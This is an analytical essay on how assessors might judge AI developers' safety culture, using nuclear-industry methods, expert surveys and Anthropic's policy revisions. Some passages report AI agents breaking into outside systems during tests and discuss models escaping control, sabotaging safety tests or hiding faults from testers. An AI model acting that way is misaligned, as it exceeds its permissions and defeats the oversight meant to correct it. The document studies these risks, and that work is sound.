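| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 35% |

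The shares of respondents who agreed with the statements about concern and about overstatement add up to 120%, so at least a fifth agreed with both. So an engineer who says colleagues exaggerate a danger may still want someone to work on it, and an assessor would be wrong to treat the remark as a sign of complacency.

Field found that the least worried respondents also knew the least about ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the prediction that systems with very different goals will share sub-goals such as staying switched on. He concludes that better explanation might help. But the worry could come before the knowledge, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The sample included only ten AI safety researchers, most of them from a single Cambridge fellowship.

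Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in early October 2026. Most saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in the social effects of its spread. Yet 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. *Unsafe at any AUC* focuses on the organization instead, arguing that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, and that constant rush and bad incentives make them more likely.

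Where assessors look depends on what they believe would cause harm. An assessor who fears misuse will look at how the developer screens its customers, while one who fears rogue agents will look at how it contains models during testing and may consider even an excellent customer-screening team irrelevant.

### Which measures reduce it

AI Impacts asked researchers what global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years. A faster pace and a slower pace each got 34%, and the current pace got 29%. Field asked when people should build AGI, and 23% said as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. Researchers who agree that the risks are serious can still recommend opposite remedies.

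Experts also dispute the value of what developers already do. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that alignment (training a model to behave as people intend), benchmarks and guardrails improve components but do not by themselves make a whole system safe. It describes model-focused auditing and documentation as "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" when nobody has considered how they lead to safe outcomes. Experts could therefore disagree about whether a developer that spends heavily on all of these practices deserves a high rating.

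### Three views of the risks

People's answers to these questions tend to cluster into risk views, which are sets of beliefs about which AI hazards matter, how likely they are and what reduces them. An assessor can expect to meet three prominent risk views among a developer's staff and critics.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, named the first view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term allows for very large effects. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organizations adopt new tools slowly, and they think people will have time to respond. They consider catastrophic misalignment speculative. They prefer to defend against misuse close to where the harm would occur. A model that writes an email can't determine whether the sender will use it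 for marketing or fraud, so email filters may do more good than restrictions on the model. They also oppose limiting control of powerful models to a few people or organizations, which they think would make society more fragile.

Those who fear a loss of control doubt that there will be time. Scher told TVW in late 2026 that superintelligent AI built with present methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). They disagree about the odds. Hinton says that nobody knows how to estimate them, while MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky expects disaster if superhuman AI is built with today's methods. The subject does not divide companies from their critics.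 *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as Hinton and Bengio.

This camp sometimes claims more support than it has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) refers to "a broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. Part of its evidence is a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That result is reason enough to take the threat seriously, but most respondents gave lower odds.

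People who put present harms first think the debate about superintelligence distracts from systems that already hurt people. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues against treating AI itself as the disaster, or studying the dangers of machines that nobody has built, especially when this draws attention from systems in use. It doesn't dismiss catastrophe, since it takes its lessons from Chernobyl, Challenger and Bhopal. It also recommends that organizations reward "curmudgeons", an idea close to the NRC's "questioning attitude". O'Donovan and colleagues likewise want policymakers to work on harms that already concern the public. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, include present harms but don't rank them first, and would judge each project on its merits.

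### Three acts that divide them

The table applies these views to three things a developer might do. The entries are inferences from the published arguments, and people who hold each view will disagree with some of them.

| Act | AI as normal technology | Loss of control | Present harms first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a model's weights | Usually prudent, because it spreads power and lets outsiders find flaws | Reckless for the most capable models, because nobody can take the weights back | Good where it opens the model to inspection, bad where it makes abuse easier |
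| Building a frontier model in order to study it | Ordinary development, though much of the learning will come from use | Either necessary research or the act that creates the danger | A weak excuse for neglecting systems already in use |
| Pausing alone | Costly, with little gain in safety | Either prudent or futile | Right if the developer uses the time to repair a known harm |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. Most researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues wanted advanced models to be open source, although the survey did not define the term. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, calls "capture and centralized control" the biggest danger from AI. On his view, a developer that withholds its weights adds to that danger, while someone who fears loss of control would credit the developer with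 restraint.

The case for building frontier models to study them is that some dangers may appear only in the most capable systems, so researchers need those systems to learn how to prevent such dangers. The objection is that this research requires creating the hazard first. An assessor can check whether a developer does the research and whether the results change its later decisions. That would expose a developer that uses research as a pretext, but it wouldn't tell the assessor whether a developer with honest motives was right to build the model.

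Even people who fear the same catastrophe disagree about whether one developer should pause on its own. If a rival builds the same models a few months later, the pause barely reduces the risk. If the developer that paused was the more careful of the two, pausing could even increase the risk. But a pause might also persuade the rival or its government to slow down, which would lower the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that halting the race requires coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

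Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, applies game theory to the related choice of whether to let AI systems start designing their own successors when another party faces the same decision. He argues that the field lacks even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes. A nuclear shift manager has an easier choice, because shutting down one reactor doesn't speed up work at a less careful plant.

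### What experts agree developers should do

Experts agree more readily about practices. In 2023 Jonas Schuett and colleagues invited 92 people they considered leading experts, from AI companies, universities and civil society, to rate 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do. The 51 who replied agreed, on average, with every statement. Five practices each had 98% agreement: risk assessment before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits of models, safety restrictions on use, and red-teaming.

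With 51 respondents, 98% means everyone but one person. The researchers also chose whom to invite, and people who work on governing AGI are more likely than others to think that it needs governing. Respondents also agreed that companies should not open-source powerful models unless they can show that doing so is sufficiently safe, whereas the much larger sample surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues leaned towards openness.

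In 2024, Risto Uuk and colleagues ran the closest follow-up to Schuett and colleagues' survey. They asked 76 experts about 27 measures, including specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons, and discrimination. Three measures stood out, with more than 60% agreement in every area of risk: reporting incidents and sharing security information, third-party audits before release, and risk assessment before release. The lower agreement may reflect the more varied respondents, but the survey also asked which measures work, whereas the earlier one had asked what companies should do.

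Audits and risk assessments before release rank near the top of both surveys, so they are the best candidates for common ground. But respondents agree much more on having them than on what they should cover. One developer could assess its model for bias and fraud, another for bioweapons and escape, and both would satisfy the statement that nearly everyone endorsed. Similarly, 72% of AI Impacts' respondents want more AI safety research, but they may have different research in mind.

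### Whether the 2026 break-ins changed this

In 2026, several developers disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside systems without authorization during tests, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, suggests that the weeks of these disclosures may be remembered as the time when fears of AI doom entered public consciousness.

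The break-ins come closer than any earlier incident to a failure that every side can recognize. The systems belonged to other people, who had not agreed to the break-ins, and the developers had not intended them. These facts hold whatever one's view of AI risk. People who think of AI as normal technology can call the episode bad computer security. Those who fear loss of control can see it as an early case of what they predicted. Critics who put present harms first can say that a company in a hurry let the harm fall on an outsider.

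Later polls show no sign that these explanations are converging. In the Cybernews poll of early October, nearly 40% of researchers wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% preferred a slower pace, but the samples and questions differ too much to measure a trend. The Nordic experts were still divided in November.

Engineers at Davis-Besse agreed about the cavity and about what would have happened if the lining had failed. After an AI break-in, experts can agree on what the agents did but still dispute what it predicts about more capable ones. An assessor can ask how the agents reached an outside system, who noticed, and how quickly the developer warned the system's owner without choosing among explanations of the agents' behavior. But whether the developer should also have stopped training similar models depends on which explanation is right.

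## Choosing the standard to judge a developer against

Suppose a developer continues training after a break-in while experts still dispute the cause. An assessor judging that decision needs a standard to compare it with, and an assessor who does not choose one deliberately will probably fall back on personal opinion.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to evaluate companies against their own safety policies, applicable regulations and industry best practices. An assessor could also use the most cautious view that a credible expert holds, or the range of views that experts can defend. The verdict can depend on which standard the assessor chooses, for example when tests cannot rule out that a new model would help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer releases it with filters that block most dangerous requests.

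| Reference standard | What the assessor asks | Likely verdict on the release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own commitments | Did its policy allow the release on that date? | Passes if the policy accepts such filters |
| Hazards named in law | Does the law name this harm, and did the developer assess it? | Passes if it did, however weak the filters |
| Common industry practice | Do comparable developers do the same? | Passes if rivals' filters are no better |
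| The most cautious credible view | Would the most worried credible expert accept it? | Fails, because nobody has shown the model to be safe |
| The range of defensible expert views | Could a defensible view support it, and did the developer consider the others? | Depends on the developer's reasons |

### The developer's own commitments

A developer can hardly object to being held to its own promises. Its staff already know those promises, which can also change what the company does. For example, Anthropic has a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. From 2023, it committed the company to stricter safeguards if its models reached set thresholds of dangerous capability. When Anthropic (2026) announced a rewrite in February 2026, it said the old version had pushed it to build better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's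 answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this work needed help from busy teams with other priorities, and that a written goal helped to coordinate them. Both accounts come from inside the company, but it is plausible that a written goal had this effect.

Developers write their own safety policies, so they can change the standard they are judged against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly commits the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risks acceptable. Readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, no longer contains that promise. It separates what the company plans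 to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit the company to following the recommendations if others don't. Protecting model weights against theft by state-backed attackers moved to the recommendations.

Suppose a developer with these policies had reached one of the higher thresholds without the required security, and had carried on because its rivals were about to do the same. In January 2026 that would have been a breach, unless the developer invoked an escape clause. In March it could have been compliant, provided the developer explained its reasoning in a published risk report and got approval from its board and a separate trust. An assessor who compared conduct only with the current policy would have judged the same conduct a breach in January and compliant in March.

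Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The thresholds had also turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not shown that it was high. And a company could not achieve some of the strictest security measures without government help.

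Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reacted badly at first but later took a more positive view. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, they point out that the old pledge had always been conditional. The 2023 text let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and the second version also allowed this when a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They note that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and they prefer openness about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. But they also say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

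Whoever is right about the rewrite, a developer's own policy has a weakness as a standard, because the developer can meet it by rewriting it, for good reasons or bad. Karnofsky asks people to judge each change on its merits, without presuming that change is bad. That is fair, but it requires a standard other than the policy.

The policy's change log is the best place to look for signs of this failure, especially where a requirement changed soon after it became hard to meet. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) records that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and then extended the interval to six months, on the grounds that haste lowered the quality of the tests. In May 2025, the month it put one security standard into effect, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that the standard had to cover. On 10 February 2026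 it wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy replaced that threshold with a higher one.

None of these changes proves bad faith. Anthropic publishes its change log and explains its reasons, which is how outsiders know about the changes, and Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year. But by July 2026 the company had issued nine versions of the policy in under three years, so an assessor must at least say which version applies. The assessor could judge each decision against the version in force at the time, compare that version with the one from a year earlier, and ask who could have refused the changes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

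Applying this standard strictly also has a drawback. A developer that promises little can't fall short by much, so the most ambitious developer is the easiest to fault. Karnofsky says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first policy if he had expected people to see later retreats as dishonourable. Williams and Freund say the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one would have required expensive safeguards or even a pause.

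### Hazards named in law

Laws are harder for a developer to rewrite. Legislators also have some authority to decide which harms count when experts can't agree, and listing those harms in law gives every developer the same minimum. The main texts are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can use to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the Code's safety chapter as a minimum standard that may influence practice worldwide.

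| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of harm | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage | Significant effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, with no fixed number |
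| Routes to harm | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without meaningful human oversight; escape from the control of its developer or user | The same kinds of weapon; crimes by a model without meaningful human intervention | The same kinds of weapon; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; any others the developer identifies |

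A model that contributed to 70 deaths would have met California's threshold of 50 but not New York's of 100. New York later amended its Act, which takes effect in January 2027, to bring it closer to California's law. Legislators had to draw the line somewhere, and nothing about the hazards explains why it should be at 50 or 100.

How the conditions combine matters even more than the numbers. Under SB 53, a catastrophe requires both a large harm and one of the listed routes. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* presents these as alternatives, so a reader might think that any cyberattack by an unsupervised model counts. An attack that hurt nobody and cost little would not itself be a catastrophe under the Act, though it might still be evidence of a catastrophic risk. An assessor should therefore work from the statute, since a summary can change which events count.

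The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is the most useful of the three for assessing culture because it addresses culture directly. Measure 8.3 commits developers who sign to promoting a healthy risk culture. Its examples include leaders who set the tone, staff who can challenge decisions, anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, and reporting channels that people use and managers act on. An outsider can check most of these without knowing how dangerous the models are.

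One example is harder to check. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* summarizes it as saying that incentives and independence should discourage staff from taking excessive systemic risks. An assessor needs a limit to judge what is excessive, and the list of hazards doesn't supply one. Developers who sign the Code agree to keep systemic risks acceptable, but each of them defines what is acceptable. An assessor who reads the two parts together learns what staff should worry about and how managers should treat worried staff, but not how worried staff should be before they stop work. The regulator-set limits that Wasil and colleagues proposed would fill this gap.

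California's law also leaves developers largely to decide how to address the harms it names. According to CalMatters, a large developer must publish a framework that describes how it incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices".

A legal list of risks also leaves some out. More of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey worried about misinformation than about rogue AI, but SB 53 does not list it. The law's list would also miss the health-care model that underestimated the needs of Black patients. A longer list is at least possible, since Wasil and colleagues' illustrative categories include discrimination, misinformation, economic shock and concentration of power, each with its own limit.

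This failure shows when staff raise a hazard and managers answer only that the law doesn't mention it, or when a developer's risk register repeats the statute's headings and contains nothing its own engineers found. Definitions can also differ within a single company. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and the company handles SB 53's definition in separate documents. An accident that could kill 200 people would be a catastrophic risk under the law but perhaps not under the policy. The assessor should ask which document a manager would consult if an engineer raised such a risk.

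### Common industry practice

When a rule names a hazard but doesn't say how to control it, inspectors in other industries often ask what competent operators do about it. British nuclear regulation has a developed form of this approach. Operators must reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means taking a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation usually start with relevant good practice, which means risk-control standards that the regulator has recognized as satisfying the law when an operator applies them properly to a suitable case.

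A practice is relevant only if it suits the particular plant and hazard, and good only if the regulator judges that it controls the risk well enough. An operator can use another method by showing that it works at least as well. Relying on established practice saves inspectors from calculating the risk of every pipe and valve, because experience has already shown which precautions work.

Novel designs often have no relevant good practice to follow. Even then, the regulator expects the operator to argue from first principles by identifying the hazards, listing the options for reducing them, and adopting each option unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. It also expects more caution as uncertainty grows. The operator may borrow practice from similar industries but has to show that it fits.

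An AI developer could use the same approach. Good practice for protecting valuable data exists in banking and defence, so an assessor can ask why a single employee could copy a model's weights without a second person's approval. There is no comparable history of practice for preventing a highly capable model from sabotaging its own safety tests. The British approach would require a developer to say what more it could do and why it had decided not to, so answering that "nobody else does more" would not be enough.

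An entire industry can follow bad practice. In 1928, two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey after the crews towing them missed weather warnings because their tugs lacked working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios, but the American judge Learned Hand held these tugs' owners liable in 1932 because radios were cheap and available, and a whole trade could be too slow to adopt them. British regulators likewise warn their inspectors that a universal practice may not be a good one.

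This danger is greater among AI developers because they copy one another. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023, and say that many modelled theirs on it. Twelve frameworks with the same structure are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if the 12 companies had reached the same answer separately. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will now use Anthropic's rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If that happened, having no pledge to pause would become common practice, even though nobody had learned anything new about whether pausing makes people safer.

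An assessor can detect a shared habit by tracing a practice to its origin and asking when anyone last tested whether it worked. If every developer justifies the practice by citing another developer, it is common but nobody has shown it to be good. The assessor can also ask a specialist from outside AI, such as a hospital safety officer, which arrangements look strange. AI has no regulator with a long record of deciding which practices are good enough, so the assessor will have to make some of those decisions and should say so in the report.

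### The most cautious credible view

Another option is to judge the developer as the most worried expert with sound reasoning would. If that expert is wrong, the developer wastes time and money, but if the reassuring experts are wrong, other people may die. This approach resembles the American rule on emergency core cooling in nuclear reactors, which required pessimistic assumptions while engineers still disagreed.

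A cautious standard works well where the hazard is clear and the precaution is not too burdensome. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models would give little help with biological weapons, so it switched on stricter safeguards without waiting for proof of danger. It later judged their burden to be reasonable. An assessor applying a cautious standard to that one question would have asked for much the same.

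The first problem with using it as a general standard is that the assessor must decide which experts are "credible". Some experts believe that nobody should build superhuman AI with present methods. If the assessor counts them as credible, every developer trying to build it fails, and a company with excellent habits gets the same grade as a reckless one. If the assessor leaves them out, that choice determines the result.

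The standard also tends to become stricter as the assessor consults more people, even if nothing else changes. The most worried member of a panel of 50 will usually be more worried than the most worried member of a panel of five from the same field, because a larger panel is more likely to include someone with an extreme view. Most other ways of combining opinions, such as taking the median, become steadier as the panel grows.

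Caution can also support opposite choices, as it does in the dispute over publishing model weights, and no developer can satisfy both sides. An assessor who calls either publishing or withholding the weights "the cautious choice" has already decided which hazard to guard against.

Excessive demands can also make a company less safe. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing model weight theft may have left too little effort for ordinary security improvements that would have helped against many threats. He also expects people who think a requirement is unreasonable to follow its letter and ignore its purpose. These are a company insider's arguments for looser rules, so they deserve some suspicion, but safety officers in other industries would recognize both problems.

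The standard has failed if every developer receives the same grade, if it gets stricter each time a more alarmed expert speaks up, or if two cautious experts condemn opposite choices. The most cautious view is still a useful source of questions. A developer should be able to say what its most worried credible critic thinks it is doing wrong, and why it disagrees.

### The range of defensible expert views

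The nuclear industry's formal procedure for combining rival models of earthquake hazard grew out of a disagreement in the 1980s. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute each carried out a large study of how often earthquakes would shake nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. For many sites, their average results were far apart. In the Livermore study, input from one of the five ground-motion experts raised the average considerably. Both studies were credible, and engineers had no agreed way to choose between them.

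The NRC, the US Department of Energy and the institute then set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee, or SSHAC. In its 1997 report, NUREG/CR-6372, the committee concluded that many of the worst pitfalls in such studies came more from how people had run them than from the seismology. In 2018 the NRC published updated guidance, NUREG-2213, which describes four levels of study. The third is a common choice for nuclear sites.

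A study of this kind assigns its participants distinct roles. Resource experts supply data and explain its limits. Proponents argue for a particular model. Evaluators weigh all the models and must set aside any loyalty to their own. A peer review panel watches from the start and can object to the procedure as well as to the science. Someone can act as a proponent on one day and an evaluator on another, but must say which role applies. The work then goes roughly as follows:

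1. The evaluators and resource experts hold a workshop to identify the questions that matter most for the hazard and the data that bear on them.
2. At a second workshop, proponents present rival models and defend them against one another and against the evaluators' questions.
3. The evaluators decide which models are technically defensible and give each one a weight. They arrange the choices as a logic tree, whose branches are the different combinations of models.
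4. At a third workshop, they see the preliminary results, learn which branches drive them, and revise anything they can't justify.
5. They document the reasons for every weight, and the review panel judges whether they considered the full range of views and explained their choices.

The aim is to represent "the center, the body, and the range" of technically defensible interpretations. The centre is the interpretation the evidence best supports, the body is how belief is spread around it, and the range includes less likely views that a competent person could still defend. If 20 seismologists favour one model and two favour another, the evaluators weight each model by how well the data support it, not by how many experts favour it. The experts don't have to agree on a single model, but they do have to agree, as far as possible, that the final picture represents the state of knowledge fairly.

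An invented example shows how much influence a minority view can have. Three models each estimate the yearly probability that shaking at a site will exceed what the plant can withstand. The mean is the sum of each probability multiplied by its weight.

| Model | Yearly probability | Weight | Contribution to the mean | Share of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 0.000006 | 4% |
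| B | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3 | 0.000030 | 22% |
| C | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.000100 | 74% |
| Total | | 1.0 | 0.000136 | 100% |

The mean is about 1 in 7,400 a year. If the evaluators had voted in proportion to the weights, model A would have won with 60%, and the official answer would have been 1 in 100,000, almost 14 times lower. The vote would have discarded model C, which has a tenth of the weight but supplies about 74% of the mean because its probability is so much higher than the others.

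This sensitivity is also a weakness. Suppose the regulator's limit is 1 in 10,000 (0.0001), so the site fails. If the evaluators cut model C's weight from 0.1 to 0.05 and gave the difference to model A, the mean would fall to 0.0000865 and the site would pass. Moving the same 0.05 from model B to model A would lower the mean by only 3%. The verdict can therefore depend on whether a minority view deserves a weight of 0.1 or 0.05, which is hard to judge. For this reason, evaluators have to write down their reasoning, and readers should see the separate results as well as the mean.

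Applying the arithmetic to AI would be easy, but the numbers would mean much less. The seismologists' models all predict the same quantity, how often the ground at a site will shake beyond a given strength. Nobody can directly check an estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year, but seismologists can compare parts of each model with instrument records and with traces of ancient earthquakes in the soil. For example, they can check how often small earthquakes occur and how quickly shaking fades with distance. The study's conclusions also don't change how faults behave.

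AI experts disagree about which outcomes to count, what would cause them and whether we can learn much about future systems from past ones. Developers change the hazard while people study it, and the study may change what developers do. A full SSHAC study can take years, and Anthropic found that more powerful models were available by the time a laboratory trial on biological risk had finished. Neutral evaluators would be hard to find, because many people with the right knowledge work for a developer, hope to, or have campaigned against one.

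The procedure may work better for narrower questions, such as how often a determined attacker would get past a particular filter. Experts would mean the same thing by success and could test their answer. Weighting rival estimates of the risk of human extinction would produce a number that looked precise but mostly reflected who had chosen the weights.

For broader questions, an assessor can use the same roles without the calculations. Proponents of different risk views each explain what they would have required of the developer in a particular decision. Evaluators, chosen for their willingness to consider several views, decide which requirements a competent person could defend. If the developer met none of the defensible requirements, the assessor can criticize its decision with some confidence. If it met some and its records show that it considered the others, the assessor should describe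 the decision as disputed. If it met some only by luck and never considered the others, its decision process was indefensible, even though the decision itself may have been defensible.

If the range of accepted expert views is too wide, it excuses almost anything. A developer that publishes its weights and one that keeps them secret can both find a respectable expert who agrees with them. Assessors should suspect that the range is too wide if years of assessments produce no criticism of a substantive decision, or if developers begin to keep a friendly expert on hand for each choice. If the range is too narrow, developers with very different habits all fail for the same reason. In both cases, assessors should have to explain why they included or excluded particular views.

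### Matching standards to traits

No single reference standard suits every trait of a safety culture. An assessor can choose a standard for each trait based on how much that trait depends on agreed engineering standards.

| Kind of attribute | Examples | Most suitable reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly depends on agreed standards | Channels for raising concerns, respect for dissent, clear responsibility for decisions | The developer's own commitments, with whistleblower law and the EU Code's examples as a minimum |
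| Cannot be judged without them | Following procedures, keeping design margins, spotting deviations | Relevant good practice where it exists, as in information security; elsewhere the developer's own procedures, which can show only that it is consistent |
| Depends on them in part | Challenging the unknown, conservative bias, judging how serious a problem is | The range of defensible expert views, with the most cautious one as a source of questions |

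The hazards named in law apply to all three kinds, as a minimum list of what the developer must have considered. They are a poor guide to how much caution is enough, because the legal texts mostly leave that to the developers.

The assessor should record these choices, and the version of each document that applies, before interviewing anyone. Otherwise, an assessor could pick whichever of the five standards supports their existing opinion of the developer.

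A developer's own commitments and its rivals' practice can set conflicting standards. A developer may promise more than its rivals do and then fall back to their level. The NRC counts failure to meet a self-imposed standard as a performance deficiency. By that rule, the developer has a deficiency, but a rival that promised nothing and behaved the same way does not. The assessor should report both the broken promise and the fact that the two behaved the same way, so that readers do not mistake the rival's clean record for better conduct.

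## Judging a questioning attitude

In nuclear safety culture, a questioning attitude means both noticing departures from what people expect and doubting the expectations themselves. The operator in the pump test noticed a departure when one gauge disagreed with the other two. A colleague who asked why everyone assumes the coolant level is fine whenever the gauges agree would be doubting the expectation.

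People can notice a departure only if they know the normal state. The operator can tell that a reading is odd because engineers have established what it should be. To doubt an expectation, people need only an assumption they can state and a reason to think it might be wrong. Such doubt is also the only protection when the normal state has itself become unsafe. *Unsafe at any AUC* cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger disaster and coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" for the way an organization gets used to a flaw until nobody sees it as one.

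AI developers know what is normal for some parts of their systems. If engineers set up a test environment without internet access, any connection to the internet is abnormal, whatever anyone believes about AI risk. Developers have much weaker expectations about what a new model will attempt. An assessor can therefore look for noticing mainly in how staff monitor infrastructure and access, and for doubting mainly in how they interpret models' behaviour and test results.

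### What the four attributes require of an AI developer

The first attribute is recognizing that the technology is special. In the NRC's examples, staff take particular care over anything that could affect the chain reaction, and executives ask probing questions about anomalies. An AI developer would have to name the activities that deserve similar care, such as running a very capable model with its safeguards switched off, which some tests require. But calling AI special can also mislead people, and *Unsafe at any AUC* objects to the idea that AI is so new that people must reinvent safety. An assessor should credit staff for expecting surprises, but not for assuming they have nothing to learn from other industries.

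To challenge the unknown, an AI developer must give someone on duty the authority to stop a run, and must have teams record their predictions before a test so that they can recognize a surprise. The NRC also expects staff to stop when they cannot carry out a procedure as written. A close equivalent is a benchmark containing tasks that no model solves. Someone should check whether those tasks have solutions before anyone treats the failures as a limit of the models.

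Under the third attribute, challenging assumptions, leaders invite objections and junior staff ask for the reasons behind decisions. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes what can happen when assumptions go unchallenged, using the example of the Boeing 737 MAX-8. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the new plane. The new plane's version differed in ways that nobody explained to pilots, and fatal accidents followed. An AI developer makes a similar assumption when it relies on safety tests of last year's model to judge a new one. Managers could list the assumptions behind each launch and ask someone from another team to challenge those assumptions.

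The NRC's examples of avoiding complacency include checking the preconditions for each job before starting it, agreeing on contingency actions in advance, and finding out how far a hidden flaw extends. An AI developer following these examples would recheck the isolation of its test environments before testing a more capable model, decide in advance how to shut the test down, and inspect every similar environment after one leaks.

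### Whose doubts count

Suppose a developer plans to release a model with expensive filters meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. One engineer doubts that the filters make the model safe, because the testers had only a week to get past them. Another doubts that the hazard is real, because the model offers little beyond a textbook. Both challenge an assumption behind the plan. An assessor who fears catastrophe may credit the first engineer with a questioning attitude and call the second complacent. An assessor who thinks such fears are exaggerated may credit the second for resisting the company's usual view.

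Mowshowitz praises the safety culture among Anthropic's technical staff because they show a greater understanding of the problem than people at other companies. He says that much of Anthropic does not share this culture, and cites the belief that all the problems are ordinary ones as one sign of this. But staff could have reached that position on AI risk by careful questioning or without ever thinking about it.

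The nuclear text's examples of doubt are also one-sided. Staff question decisions that seem contrary to safety, but nobody questions whether decay heat is dangerous. This bias does little harm at a reactor, because no competent engineer would doubt that danger.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, July 2026) proposes norms that also lean toward doubting claims of safety. Navaie wants researchers to treat a claim of safety as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, and to scrutinize every such claim "as though it were false". The more severe and irreversible the possible failure, the stronger the evidence should be. His eight principles apply to research claims and do not certify that any system is safe.

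Navaie justifies this asymmetry by arguing that a wrong claim of safety could lead to an irreversible disaster. That is a good reason to act cautiously while a doubt remains open, which is the subject of conservative decision-making, but it does not justify examining one kind of doubt less honestly than the other. A developer that never asks whether a hazard is real can't discover that a precaution is useless, and will keep spending effort on it that is needed for other hazards.

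One-sided doubt can also become impossible to satisfy. Navaie notes that a model might hide its faults from testers, so that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. That can be true of a particular suspicious pass, but it can't be true of every result. Suppose a team puts the chance that a model is hiding dangerous behaviour at 20%. That figure has to equal the average of what the team would believe after each result, weighted by how likely the result is:

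P(hiding) = P(pass) × P(hiding | pass) + P(fail) × P(hiding | fail)

If a team sees a 20% chance of a problem and a failed test would raise that to 60%, a pass must lower it below 20%, even if only to 18%. A team has made a mistake if it would be more worried whatever the result, or if it would find a pass reassuring but dismiss a failure as a quirk of the test.

### A test for both kinds of doubt

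An assessor can avoid taking sides by examining what the organization did with a doubt, using the same four questions in each case.

| Question | Doubt that the model is safe | Doubt that the hazard is real |
|---|---|---|
| Did the organization write down what it expected? | How often it expected testers to get past the filters | How much it expected the model to help a novice without filters |
| Did it say what would change its mind? | A success rate that would delay the release | A result so small that it would relax the filters |
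| Did it answer the doubt on its merits? | Someone dealt with the point about the short testing time | Someone dealt with the comparison with textbooks |
| Did it act on the result? | It extended the testing, or explained why a week was enough | It changed the filters, or explained why they were still needed |

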